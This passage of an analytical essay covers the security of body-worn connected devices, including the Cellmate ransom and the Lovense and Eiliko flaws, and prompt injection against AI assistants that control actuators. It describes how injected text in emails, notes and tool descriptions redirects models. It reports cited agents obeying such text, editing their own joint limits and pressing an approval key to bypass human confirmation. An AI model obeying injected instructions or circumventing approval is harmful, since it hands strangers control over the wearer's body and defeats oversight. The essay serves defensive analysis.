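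Qiui's founder, Jake Guo, said it was "simply not true" that wearers could get stuck. Hong Kong Free Press reported that he advised them to contact customer support and, if they couldn't, to break open the lock's cap with a screwdriver. Qiui demonstrated this in a video called "When nothing else works". Lomas doubted that a wearer could angle the screwdriver correctly, and his colleague Ken Munro called forcing one so close to the genitals "very unwise". Even if the method works, it is a poor substitute for a built-in release.

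Guo also argued that a traditional steel cage with a padlock is riskier, since a wearer who loses the key would need a grinder or bolt-cutter. He may be right about the risk to any one wearer, but a flaw in Qiui's server could have trapped thousands of people at once, including those who had been careful.

In January 2021 Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, reported that someone had taken control of Cellmates and was demanding bitcoin from their owners. One owner received a demand for 0.02 bitcoin, then worth about $750, but wasn't wearing the lock. Another man, who was wearing his, told Motherboard that he initially thought his partner was playing a game with him. After he paid, the hacker demanded more, and the man eventually freed himself with bolt cutters, cutting his skin.

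Publishing Lomas's report was probably the right choice, even though it may have given the hacker the idea. Qiui had known about the problem for months, and keeping quiet would have left wearers with no reason to take the lock off or update the app. Publication wasn't enough to protect everyone, as the man's injury shows.

Qiui's European distributor contacted Pen Test Partners in December and blamed the mobile app. The researchers pointed out that the flaws were in the server, and in January they received a report from a separate security test of the server. On 27 January they added a note to their article recording the claim that the app and server problems were resolved, but they didn't say they had checked this themselves.

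### Lovense, 2025

In March 2025, a researcher known as BobDaHacker reported two flaws in Lovense's apps. One let anyone find the email address behind a public username. Engadget's *A Lovense security flaw may be letting people take over accounts* describes the other, which let anyone with that address take over the account without a password. This also worked on administrators' accounts. The email leak was especially dangerous for webcam performers, who often share their usernames publicly but have good reason to hide their identities.

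Lovense Connect was one of the products whose accounts could be taken over. Kaspersky describes it as an app that receives commands from outside services and passes them to a toy. A stranger with a stolen account might therefore have been able to control the owner's toy, but neither Engadget nor Kaspersky reports that anyone did.

Lovense pays for reports like these through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting or selling it. Engadget and DIGIT put the total reward at $3,000, while Kaspersky puts it at $4,000 and says BobDaHacker shared it with another researcher, Eva. None of them explains the difference.

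A company that pays a bounty for a flaw may still not fix it. According to Kaspersky, Lovense had already paid another researcher for the account takeover in 2023 and said that it was fixed. The researcher replied that it wasn't and got no answer. Lovense offered two free sex toys to someone else who reported both flaws that year. Kaspersky traces similar warnings about email addresses back to 2016. Kaspersky is a security company retelling what researchers said, so its account favours their side, but reports from several people over several years are hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

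Lovense told BobDaHacker that fixing the email leak could take 14 months. It had rejected a one-month fix because everyone would have had to update immediately and older versions of the app would have stopped working properly. BobDaHacker published the findings in late July 2025, about four months after the first report.

The accounts of what happened next disagree:

- Lovense had already told the researchers that the account takeover was fixed. Kaspersky gives the supposed date as April and Engadget gives it as May. The researchers said that they could still do it.
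- A Lovense spokesperson said that the company had fixed the email leak at the end of June. BobDaHacker disputed this too.
- ThaiCERT's *Lovense Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Hijack Accounts and Expose User Emails* (2025) says that Lovense completed both patches on 30 July, two days after the public backlash began.
- Kaspersky also says that Lovense patched both flaws two days after publication, but adds that BobDaHacker could still find any user's email address in early August.

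Some of the disagreement may be about what "fixed" means. On 30 July, Lovense said that an update was on its way to the app stores, and that the issue would be completely resolved once everyone had installed it and the company had disabled the older versions. A company could truthfully say it had written a fix while strangers were still exploiting the old app, but the date that matters to the wearer is when strangers can no longer use the flaw.

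In a statement published in Erotic Trade Only's *Lovense responds to security concerns*, the company's chief executive, Dan Liu, said that both flaws were fully fixed. He said the 14 months had been for a larger rebuild of the system, which the company had finished far ahead of schedule. That may be true, but finishing so soon after the bad publicity makes the original estimate seem to reflect the company's priorities. Liu called accusations of neglect "unfounded".

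Liu also said there was no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Kaspersky reports that the creator of a people-search website and some friends had apparently been using the flaws to collect email addresses and identify users. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how many people they identified. Still, a company that doesn't notice an intrusion will have no evidence of it, so Liu's assurance is weaker than it sounds.

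Liu added that Lovense was considering legal action over "erroneous reports". When TechCrunch asked whether it meant journalists or the researcher, the company didn't clarify, according to SC UK's *Lovense Security Bugs Fixed*. The ambiguity could discourage other researchers from reporting flaws to Lovense, which relies on outsiders to find them.

### The Eiliko robots, 2026

In October 2026 The Verge reported a flaw in Eiliko, a small talking companion robot made by Energize Lab that has a language model inside it. Azdoufal, who had found the flaw in DJI's vacuums, discovered that he could read 13 million conversations from what seemed to be all 68,000 active robots. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

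A reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko robot, talked to it for ten minutes and asked whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. The reassurance was baseless because a language model generally cannot check who can read the company's database.

Azdoufal could also change how the robot behaved. In the Polish news report *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*, Bliźniuk (2026) explains that an outsider could alter both the robot's memory and the instructions sent to its language model. After he did this, the reporter's Eiliko made up a story about a car crash that had killed both of the reporter's parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test, it issued sexually explicit, coercive commands.

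Some safeguards still worked. For instance, the robot warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. But a model may refuse only some bad instructions, so the server still needs to block strangers, especially when they can keep trying.

The server let Azdoufal edit the model's real instructions. To the reporter, this must have looked a lot like prompt injection, since somebody else's words had changed what the model did, but Azdoufal didn't have to trick the model into treating an ordinary message as an instruction. The remedy is to secure the server, because a model that ignored every suspicious email would have been just as vulnerable.

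Azdoufal said an attacker could make the same changes to every Eiliko at once. He demonstrated access to data from the whole fleet, but the reported changes were to a single robot, so his claim about the rest is credible but untested. Energize Lab didn't respond to him or to journalists, who tried more than ten email addresses and wrote to employees on LinkedIn. Neither TechSpot nor Bliźniuk reports a fix.

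Eiliko isn't a device for the body, and its words did more harm in these tests than its movements. The doll that Lovense showed at CES is meant to have a similar memory of past conversations and to connect to sex toys over Bluetooth. If its servers had the same weakness, a stranger might influence a connected toy's motor as well as the doll's conversation.

### A medical comparison

In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that Medtronic was recalling its MiniMed 508 and MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps. The pumps communicate by radio with accessories such as blood glucose meters, and the FDA warned that an unauthorised person nearby could connect to a pump and change its settings. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal.

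The FDA had no confirmed reports that anyone had been hurt this way, and an attacker would have to be close to the patient, but it acted because the possible harm was so severe. By that reasoning, the Cellmate was also an obvious candidate for a recall, because an attacker could be anywhere and the lock could cause a permanent injury. Instead, one retailer withdrew it. The responses differed partly because medical devices and sex toys are subject to different laws.

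Medtronic couldn't adequately fix the old pumps with a software update, so it offered patients replacements. It had identified about 4,000 people in the United States who might be using the old pumps. The FDA told patients that, until they switched, they should watch for the pump's alarms and cancel any dose they hadn't intended. They couldn't simply take the pump off, as someone can with a vibrator, because they still needed insulin.

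### Is every security flaw a safety flaw?

Security is about preventing people from doing things they aren't allowed to do, and safety is about preventing harm. The two clearly overlap. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who studies robot security, goes further in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025): "Robots are only safe if secure." Applied to devices on the body, the argument might go like this:

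1. A security flaw lets an outsider do something that the wearer hasn't allowed.
2. On a device worn on the body, this includes controlling the actuator.
3. An outsider who controls the actuator can harm the wearer.
4. Therefore, every security flaw in such a device is a safety flaw.

The Cellmate's locking flaw let outsiders send commands that could keep the lock shut, and at least one man got hurt escaping. It would have been a safety flaw even if no one had ever exploited it, because it could trap wearers.

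Even here, the third premise depends on the hardware. With a reliable manual release on the Cellmate, the same server flaw would have annoyed most wearers instead of forcing them to get tools to remove the device. Guo in effect claimed that a screwdriver was such a release. An insecure device can therefore still be physically safe if its worst possible behaviour is harmless. The premise is easier to defend if harm includes psychological harm, since a stranger's control can be traumatic at any intensity.

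The second premise is false for the Lovense email leak, because someone who knows a performer's email address can harass them but can't control the device without another way in.

A stranger could also take over the account with only the email address, so the leak was one step in a possible route to the toy. This is a good reason to assess flaws together, because two engineers looking at them separately might have called one a privacy problem and the other hard to exploit. But it doesn't make the second premise true. If Lovense had fixed only the account takeover, the route to the motor would have been closed, but the leak would still have been a security flaw.

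A stalker who learns a performer's real name could do far worse than run their vibrator for ten seconds, so calling something "only" a privacy flaw is no excuse for leaving it open for 14 months. But if potential harm were enough to make it a safety flaw, with or without an actuator, a leak from a dating site would be one too. That definition would also hide a difference that matters to the engineer, because a weaker motor or a stop button can limit the damage from a hijacking but can't stop a stalker.

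The remedies for security and safety problems can conflict. Shutting down Qiui's server would have protected users' data but trapped anyone wearing the lock. Disabling an old app is a sensible way to close a leak, but doing it mid-session might also disable the wearer's stop button. A company that treats security and safety as the same thing could easily miss this.

The claim is much more plausible if narrowed to say that a security flaw is a safety flaw when, alone or together with other flaws, it lets an outsider control the actuator or stops the wearer from controlling it. The Cellmate's locking flaw qualifies on its own. The Lovense leak qualifies only in combination with the account takeover, and only if a stolen account could run a toy. Lovense could have settled this by testing one of its own toys.

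## Prompt injection and the control of physical devices

The assistant in the invented example has permission to run the vibrator, so a stranger who gets the assistant to obey a piece of text can run it too. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of attack to the confused deputy, an old security problem in which a privileged program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

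### Why models confuse content with instructions

An email program can display the words "print this page" without printing anything, because it keeps its commands separate from the messages it displays. A language model has no such separation, because the app combines the developer's rules, the tool descriptions, the wearer's request and the text of any emails into one sequence, and the model bases its next words on all of it. Apps label the parts, and developers train models to follow the labels, but this learned behavior sometimes fails.

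Suppose the wearer asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction about the vibrator. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) describes this as two sets of instructions competing for control of the model. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it may write a valid tool call, which the rest of the chain will carry out as usual.

Prompt injection can succeed even when the model identifies where the text came from. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues photographed a robot's workspace with printed notes in view and asked three models to plan where the robot should put some fruit. The notes redirected Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0% of the time, GPT-4o 27.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4%. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the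 note.

The success rate is therefore roughly the share of trials in which a model mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it complied. That is about 27% for GPT-4o (35.1% × 76.7%) and about 5% for Qwen (24.2% × 20.7%). Qwen did better partly because it mentioned the notes less often, but to protect the wearer, an assistant asked to summarise an email must read the text and still decline to follow instructions in it.

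Notes disguised as official orders worked best, and plain labels never worked. The models seem to have responded to how authoritative a note sounded, since they had no way to check who wrote it.

### What counts as prompt injection

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types into the conversation, as a friend might after picking up the wearer's unlocked phone. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email or a calendar invitation. Indirect injection is the bigger worry here, because anyone who can send the wearer an email can attempt it.

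Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its developer's rules. A wearer who gets the assistant to exceed an intensity limit may be acting unwisely but remains in control. In indirect injection, the wearer makes an innocent request, but someone else controls the outcome. An attacker can also hijack a device remotely without involving the model.

An honest misunderstanding can look the same to the wearer as a prompt injection. If the wearer asks for "a bit more" and the assistant sets the device to 0.9, it has misread a real instruction. If it mistakes film dialogue for a request, it has treated a third party's words as the wearer's. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the second error as a kind of prompt injection even if nobody meant any harm. That seems right, because the assistant makes the same error in a deliberate attack.

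Most of what the assistant in the invented example reads is untrusted in this sense:

- Emails and messages can come from anyone who has the wearer's address.
- Web pages can contain text from many people. Anthropic treats every page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible source of malicious instructions.
- The partner's chat is a harder case, because the wearer has authorised the partner to do some things. If the partner's limit is 0.6 and the assistant treats their messages as the wearer's own, the partner gains the wearer's full permissions.
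- Shared character files, which users swap to give a companion a personality, are text by strangers that an app may load alongside its own instructions.
- Tool descriptions come from whoever wrote the connector. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in them.

Anything printed within view of Human Operator's camera is another possible source of prompt injection. A companion with a long memory carries a further risk. Chu notes that a document an agent reads today can corrupt its memory and affect an unrelated conversation weeks later.

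### Evidence from homes, glasses and robots

Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that text written by outsiders could cause Google's Gemini assistant to operate appliances in a user's home. Google learned of this in February 2025 and worked with the researchers on fixes, according to Android Authority.

In its own account that June, Google thanked the three researchers and described several layers of defence. It filters out content that looks malicious, reminds the model to stick to the user's task, removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm some risky actions, and notifies users when it has blocked an attack. The account gives deleting a calendar event as its example of a risky action and doesn't discuss appliances. In April 2026 Gavish, of Google's AI security team, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*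 that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and estimated that the fixes could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. They called the operational impact on appliances minor because the user could easily reverse it. A user can undo a change to a light, but not an unwanted touch or a painful muscle contraction.

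There appears to be no public case of an attacker using prompt injection to operate a device on someone's body. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people use such systems, and a wearer who felt a device's motor change might never trace it to instructions injected through an email.

The closest published work involves smart glasses. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed text in real rooms, took more than 200 photographs through Meta's glasses and showed them to 12 models. The text could make a model tell a visually impaired wearer that stairs were flat ground. The attack's headline success rate in real settings is up to 60%, but in bright photographs taken within two metres, one model failed every time on three of the six tasks. The glasses have no actuator, so bad advice can hurt wearers only if they act on it.

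Robot arms are a better guide to what happens when the model controls the motor. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested three recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6-Astra, on 36 simulated tasks. Indirect injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Those percentages match nine or ten successes out of 11, so the differences between models mean little. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in the recorded runs.

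Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real arm, once each, and the model completed all five harmful actions. None of the tasks involved injection; they were either harmful requests or ordinary requests that were dangerous in that setting, such as wiping a bare memory module with a wet tissue. The simulated results show that recent models will follow injected instructions when they have a robot to control, but the real-arm runs show only that the models' plans can work on hardware.

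### Training the model and filtering its input

The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act on the text, the model or the model's actions. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with ten existing ones on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks in simulated banking, travel, office work and messaging. All the results below use GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

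| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so the model can recognise it | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0.9% | 43.3% |
| Progent | Applies access rules to each tool call | 7.2% | 63.4% |
| CaMeL | Keeps outside text away from the model that uses tools | 0.0% | 30.0% |
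| AgentSys | Lets only structured answers out of isolated text | 0.8% | 64.4% |

A defence can block nearly every attack and still be a poor choice if it stops the model from completing ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the model failed about a third of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete, and with CaMeL it failed more than half. AgentSys had the best balance between blocking attacks and completing tasks, though its own developers ran the comparison.

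Training the model to resist injection avoids much of this drawback, and newer models resist it much better. Anthropic reports that, among its tests of agents, Claude Opus 5 improved most in resistance to injection. According to The Decoder, all the attacks failed in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

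These rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A model with a low rate in a web browser may therefore have a high one when it reads private messages and runs a motor.

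Filters work best when the model can do its job without the text. Samarakoon and colleagues covered all the writing in their photographs before the models saw them, and no attack succeeded. This didn't affect the fruit-sorting, but it wouldn't work for a robot that has to read a medicine label or an assistant that summarises email. Li and colleagues blurred only text that a second model judged risky. For the model that attacks had fooled every time on three tasks, the attack success rate fell to between 12% and 15%. Filters can also miss disguised wording, which got past commercial ones up to 100% of the time in tests cited by Kashyap and colleagues.

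Sensor data also needs protection. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that interpret readings from wearable motion sensors. An attack on such a model might make a fall look like normal walking. Ordinary text defences recovered only a little of the accuracy lost to attacks. The paper's own system checked whether the text was consistent with the sensor readings and reduced attack success by an average of 30%, adding less than a tenth of a second of delay. The tests used public datasets and no actuator.

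Too much suspicion can also be dangerous, because a system may fail to act when it should. Zhang and colleagues recorded 17 short scenes in a home and tested nine arrangements of AI models on them. Only three scenes required action, two with genuine commands and one with a real fall. Eight arrangements took no action in any of the three, the ninth acted in one, and all nine missed the fall. Overall accuracy was almost meaningless, since a system that never did anything would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes. The test was tiny and used models far behind today's best. Still, an assistant this cautious might ignore a wearer who says "stop", which is a good reason not to route stop commands through an injection filter.

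### Checking actions and isolating text

Another approach is to check the model's planned actions in case it has been fooled. Samarakoon and colleagues used the same model, in a separate conversation, to check whether the plan matched the original command. The attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 4.1% for GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 2.9% for Gemini. The checker also received the photograph containing the note, so the note could mislead it too.

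PlanGuard tries to defend against prompt injection with a planner that receives only the user's request and the list of available tools. The planner lists the tool calls that the request could justify. If the assistant then tries to use a tool that isn't in the plan, ordinary software blocks the call. If the tool is in the plan but the call's values differ from the planned ones, another model judges whether the difference is innocent.

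Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks that include unlocking smart locks. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero and wrongly blocked 1.49% of legitimate actions. Without the second model, it wrongly blocked between 27% and 38%. The reduction in successful attacks would be smaller in practice, because the researchers had told the unprotected model to follow any command it found in a tool's output.

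In the invented example, PlanGuard should work well when the wearer asks for an email summary, because that request doesn't require `set_intensity`. It would help much less if the wearer had asked the assistant to adjust the vibrator to suit the partner's messages, because the tool would then be on the list and the judging model would have to decide whether 0.9 was what the wearer wanted. Its input would also include the assistant's own reasoning, which the untrusted text may have influenced.

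AgentSys focuses on keeping injected text away from the main model. It reports that in the undefended system, attacks on four-step tasks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived at the first step, compared with 15.4% at the second. The text stayed in the conversation, so the model reread it at every later step. A companion chat that lasts all evening would give an attack many more chances to succeed.

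Before AgentSys opens an email, the main model has to specify what information to extract, such as a sender and a date. A separate worker model reads the email and fills in those fields, and ordinary software rejects any answer that isn't in a structured format. Before the worker can take an action with outside effects, a checker without access to the email must approve it. Isolation alone reduced successful attacks to 2.2%, but the model completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks. Adding the other checks reduced successful attacks to 0.8% and raised task completion to 64.4%.

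Its weak point is a field that can hold any text, because the worker might copy the stranger's instruction into it. A connector for the vibrator could avoid this by accepting only a few fixed answers, such as "softer" or "stop".

### Enforcing rules outside the model

Ordinary software can also enforce rules without judging anyone's words. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which runs in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. It compares what the agent's programs do, such as opening files or contacting other computers, with the task the user requested. It blocks any operation that doesn't fit the task and lets the agent continue with the rest.

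Argus was tested with four models on a live system, using 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. It stopped between 61.1% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, averaging 74.1%, and the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness. Argus would probably be less effective for a toy because, at the level where it operates, a command to the vibrator may look the same whether the wearer or an email prompted it. A useful rule would therefore have to be in the connector, where the software still has access to the intensity and duration.

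A rule outside the model is a reliable safeguard only if the model can't change or bypass it. In one of Sun and Zhang's tasks, an email led the agent to edit the file that set the range of the robot's joints, and the new limit would have applied to every later session. In another, the robot bypassed a request for human approval by physically pressing the key that confirmed a software installation. Designers should therefore store the wearer's limits where the assistant can't edit them, and have the wearer confirm commands with a control that the assistant can't operate.

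AgentSys, PlanGuard and Argus have been tested only on software tasks. Samarakoon and colleagues tested their defences on photographs of a real workspace without running the robotic arm, and Sun and Zhang ran a real arm but didn't test a defence on it. How well any of these defences would protect someone wearing a device is still unknown.

### Should a model that reads untrusted text control the device?

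A cautious engineer might argue that a model that reads untrusted text should not control any device on the body, because no defence against prompt injection is complete. The argument also assumes that an attacker who fools the model can use everything it controls, that the result could be serious, and that the model's benefits don't justify the remaining risk.

Defences based on a model's judgement are almost certainly incomplete. Gavish concedes this, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. The perfect scores are consistent with this, because even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can try many times, for example by sending a hundred emails.

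Unlike other defences, removing access can be complete. If the model that reads email has no tool for controlling the vibrator, no email can make it call one. This protection holds as long as the email reader can't pass free text to another model that has the tool. The claim that no defence is complete is therefore false if it includes removing access, which is what the engineer recommends.

An attacker who fools the model gains only the model's control over the device. If the assistant can stop a vibrator or lower its intensity but can't raise it, a stranger who controlled the assistant completely could interrupt the session and do little else. Caps on intensity and duration would also limit the damage.

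One bad command to a muscle stimulator or a lock could cause serious physical harm. A vibrator is unlikely to injure anyone in a few seconds, but a stranger who starts it by emailing instructions to the model has in effect touched the wearer without consent, which can be traumatic at any intensity. Prompt injection could therefore plausibly cause serious harm even through a weak device, and a cap on intensity wouldn't prevent it.

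The best objection is that the rule would prohibit things people reasonably want. AIDHD built its bridge so that Claude could decide from the conversation what the toy does. A person who can't easily use their hands may depend on an assistant for both their messages and their devices. A couple may specifically want untrusted text, the partner's words, to set the pace. People often accept small risks for pleasure and convenience, and it would be odd to forbid adults from doing so here.

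This shows that the benefits matter, but it doesn't show that the assistant needs unrestricted control to provide them. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh benefits against a remaining risk only when no further reduction is practicable. Here, several reductions are practicable:

- One assistant can handle email and another can run the vibrator, with no free text passing between them.
- The partner can use the controls in their own app, which already have limits, instead of relying on the assistant to interpret their messages.
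- Once the assistant has read outside text, it can remain free to soften or stop the vibrator, while the wearer has to press a button to start or strengthen it.
- If the wearer wants the vibrator to stop whenever their boss writes, ordinary software can check the sender's address without showing the message to a model.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a working agent with narrower authority. The developers wrote each of the agent's tools by hand and let the user grant or revoke access immediately. They tested it with a real light and some dummy devices, and deliberately left out critical devices. This somewhat supports the engineer's rule where a mistake could be dangerous, though the developers reported no measurements of how much safety the narrower tools added.

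The engineer's conclusion is too broad, because it would prevent the assistant from even stopping the vibrator. A better rule is that a model that has read untrusted text shouldn't start a device, increase its intensity or lock it without separate approval from the wearer. For a vibrator, the wearer could give that approval in advance, for example by allowing any intensity up to 0.4 until ten o'clock, with ordinary software enforcing both limits. An injected instruction could still run the motor at 0.3 during that time, which is within the approved limit, even though the wearer never agreed to let the person who injected it choose the intensity.

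## Wrong commands without an attacker

Suppose the wearer asks the assistant for something gentle and it starts the vibrator at nearly full power. The assistant chose too high an intensity. The wearer is willing, the partner isn't involved, and no stranger has broken into the app or hidden instructions in an email.

It can be hard to tell whether a number is wrong because a word like "gentle", unlike a request for a table for four, has no official value, and published projects disagree about it. A command can reasonably be defined as wrong if the wearer wouldn't have chosen it knowing what it would do to their body. This includes a command that matches the request exactly but is dangerous in the circumstances, such as muscle stimulation requested by someone with an implanted defibrillator who doesn't know the risk.

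### Five kinds of wrong command

Wrong commands to a device on the body fall into roughly five groups:

- Wrong target: the wearer has two devices connected, and a command meant for one goes to the other. With a muscle stimulator, the left hand might move instead of the right.
- Wrong size or unit: the model sends 0.9 when the wearer wanted 0.2, or sends a sensible number in the wrong unit. If it sends 10 to mean 10% and the device counts in twenty steps, the motor runs at half power. A duration of 30 could be half a minute in one tool and half an hour in another.
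- Missing duration: the command starts the motor but doesn't specify when it should stop.
- Outdated picture of the body: the assistant set the vibrator to 0.6, and the partner has since turned it down to 0.1. The wearer asks for a little more, and the assistant sends 0.7. The same thing can happen when the wearer has moved an electrode since setup.
- Correct command, too late: the wearer asks for a stronger setting, nothing happens, and they press stop. The command then arrives and restarts the motor.

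Research on software agents sorts errors differently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, reproduces a list of seven types of tool-call error. Some, such as an invented function name, would never reach a motor because the software would reject the call. Others matter more when the device is on a body. Repeating a ten-minute vibration command can double the time the motor runs, whereas a repeated weather lookup wastes only a little money. The list omits lateness, presumably because a weather forecast that takes twenty seconds to arrive is still correct.

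### Valid calls with wrong values

All five kinds of error can produce a valid command. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, checked the failed tool calls of seven leading models. Only 2.1% broke the tool's required format, and the rest were well formed but contained wrong values. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) also reports that most of the models it tested consistently produced incorrect values. A connector that only checks whether the intensity is a number between 0 and 1 would therefore miss most mistakes.

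The error rates look alarming. On Yu and colleagues' cloud networking benchmark (a standard set of test problems), even leading models got fewer than half of the calls right. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 33.4% right when shown no examples.

These figures are a poor guide to errors in controlling a vibrator, though. The networking calls contain lists inside other lists, settings that are required only when another setting has a certain value, and identifiers that the model has to copy from earlier results. One wrong field makes the whole call count as wrong. The invented assistant's `set_intensity` call is much simpler because it takes only two numbers.

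Keeping those numbers up to date is harder. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that capable models carry old values forward as a chain of calls gets longer. The assistant that sends 0.7 because the old value of 0.6 is still in its conversation is making this kind of mistake, and it has many chances to do so in a session that lasts all evening.

Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity just before it wrote each value, to help detect wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect value, it ranked the correct one higher 98.6% of the time. An app could use a similar classifier to decide when to check with the wearer before sending a value. But the classifier was less accurate outside the data, model and settings it was trained on, and training it requires correct answers. Nobody has a list of correct intensities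 for "gentle", so a developer would have to collect them from each wearer.

### The Chicago muscle stimulator

Pedro Lopes's lab at the University of Chicago has studied wrong commands much more closely than the hackathon team behind Human Operator. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves people's muscles to help them use unfamiliar objects. The researchers compared its instructions with those of experts, then deliberately gave people wrong instructions to see what they would do.

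A wearer might ask for help with a type of window they have never opened. Camera glasses film the window, and a suit with motion sensors records the wearer's pose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then writes a short tutorial for the task, turns it into movements that suit the wearer's pose, and matches each movement against a list of those the electrodes can produce.

The model chooses the joint, direction and angle, but a person calibrates the current beforehand for each muscle, at a level that moves the limb without pain. This division of work is sensible because the model can't sense how strong a contraction is. It also rules out the most obvious size error, a contraction far stronger than the wearer can tolerate.

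Ordinary software then checks every movement against a table of joint limits and the wearer's current pose. It blocks movements that no body could make, such as turning the neck 180 degrees, and movements that a joint can't make from its present position. Where it can, it shares the movement with the next joint towards the torso. In one example, the model asks for 45 degrees at the wrist. The software moves the wrist by 14 degrees and the elbow by the remaining 31:

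14° + 31° = 45°

The window task required a similar correction. The model determined that the handle had to turn 180 degrees but assigned the whole rotation to the wrist, which cannot turn that far, so the software added movement at the elbow and shoulder.

These rules can show only that a movement is possible. Bending the elbow by 31 degrees moves the whole forearm, so a plan can stay within every joint's limits and still put the hand in the wrong place. The limits in the table are also general and don't account for an injury such as a sprained wrist. Users can tell the system about a weakness, but it stores this in the model's instructions, so the protection depends on the model following them.

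### Confirming and stopping a movement

Before applying any current, the Chicago system announces which parts of the body it will move and waits for the wearer to say "continue". The announcement "I am going to move your right foot" could reveal that the system has chosen the wrong body part, but not the wrong angle or duration, because it includes neither. The wearer can also preview the movement through weaker stimulation, which produces either a slight movement or only a tingle.

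Once a movement has begun, several things can end it:

- The wearer can say "stop" or "pause". The program handles these commands in a separate process, so they remain available while the rest of the system is busy.
- The wearer can move against the stimulation. The motion sensors detect this and the software stops the interaction.
- If the joint hasn't moved noticeably after three seconds, the software stops that stimulation. Depending on the wearer's settings, it then skips to the next movement or ends the whole sequence.

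Moving against the stimulation is a particularly good way to stop it, because people may do so instinctively and don't have to find a button. This method would be hard to use with a vibrator, which doesn't push the wearer in any direction they could resist.

After a group of movements, the system takes a photograph, and the model decides whether to continue, skip a step or repeat one up to five times. This helps correct outdated information about the task. For example, if the pill bottle is already open, the system doesn't need to keep twisting the cap.

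### Comparison with expert instructions

Three of the researchers, who had 23 years of combined experience with EMS, spent about 20 hours writing the best instructions they could for 12 tasks, including gripping a golf club, opening a childproof pill bottle and freeing a cycling shoe from its pedal. The researchers then measured how much they would have to change the system's instructions to match their own. They repeated the comparison with parts of the system removed, and with a plain GPT-4.1 given only the list of possible movements and the required format.

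| Version | Average distance from the experts, weighted | Average distance, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without the wearer's pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without context, such as the camera image and location | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without body knowledge, such as joint limits | 30.8 | 13 |
| Plain model | 45.6 | 19 |

Ho and colleagues summarise this as about three times fewer errors than the plain model. That is true of the weighted distance, but without the weights the full system makes about half as many errors as the plain model. There was only one set of instructions per task for each version, so the difference between 10 and 11 could easily be chance.

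The weights matter even more when the results are used as evidence of safety. The scoring deducts 6 points for a missing movement, 2 for a movement on the wrong side of the body, and 1 for an unnecessary movement. This suits a measure of how useful the instructions are, because a missing step may leave the window shut. For safety, the order should be closer to the reverse, because an unnecessary contraction might strain a muscle, while a missing one won't.

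A better result for safety is that only the plain model and the version without body knowledge ever generated movements beyond a joint's limits. The joint rules eliminated that error in these tests. They didn't make the plans correct, since even the full system never matched the experts perfectly.

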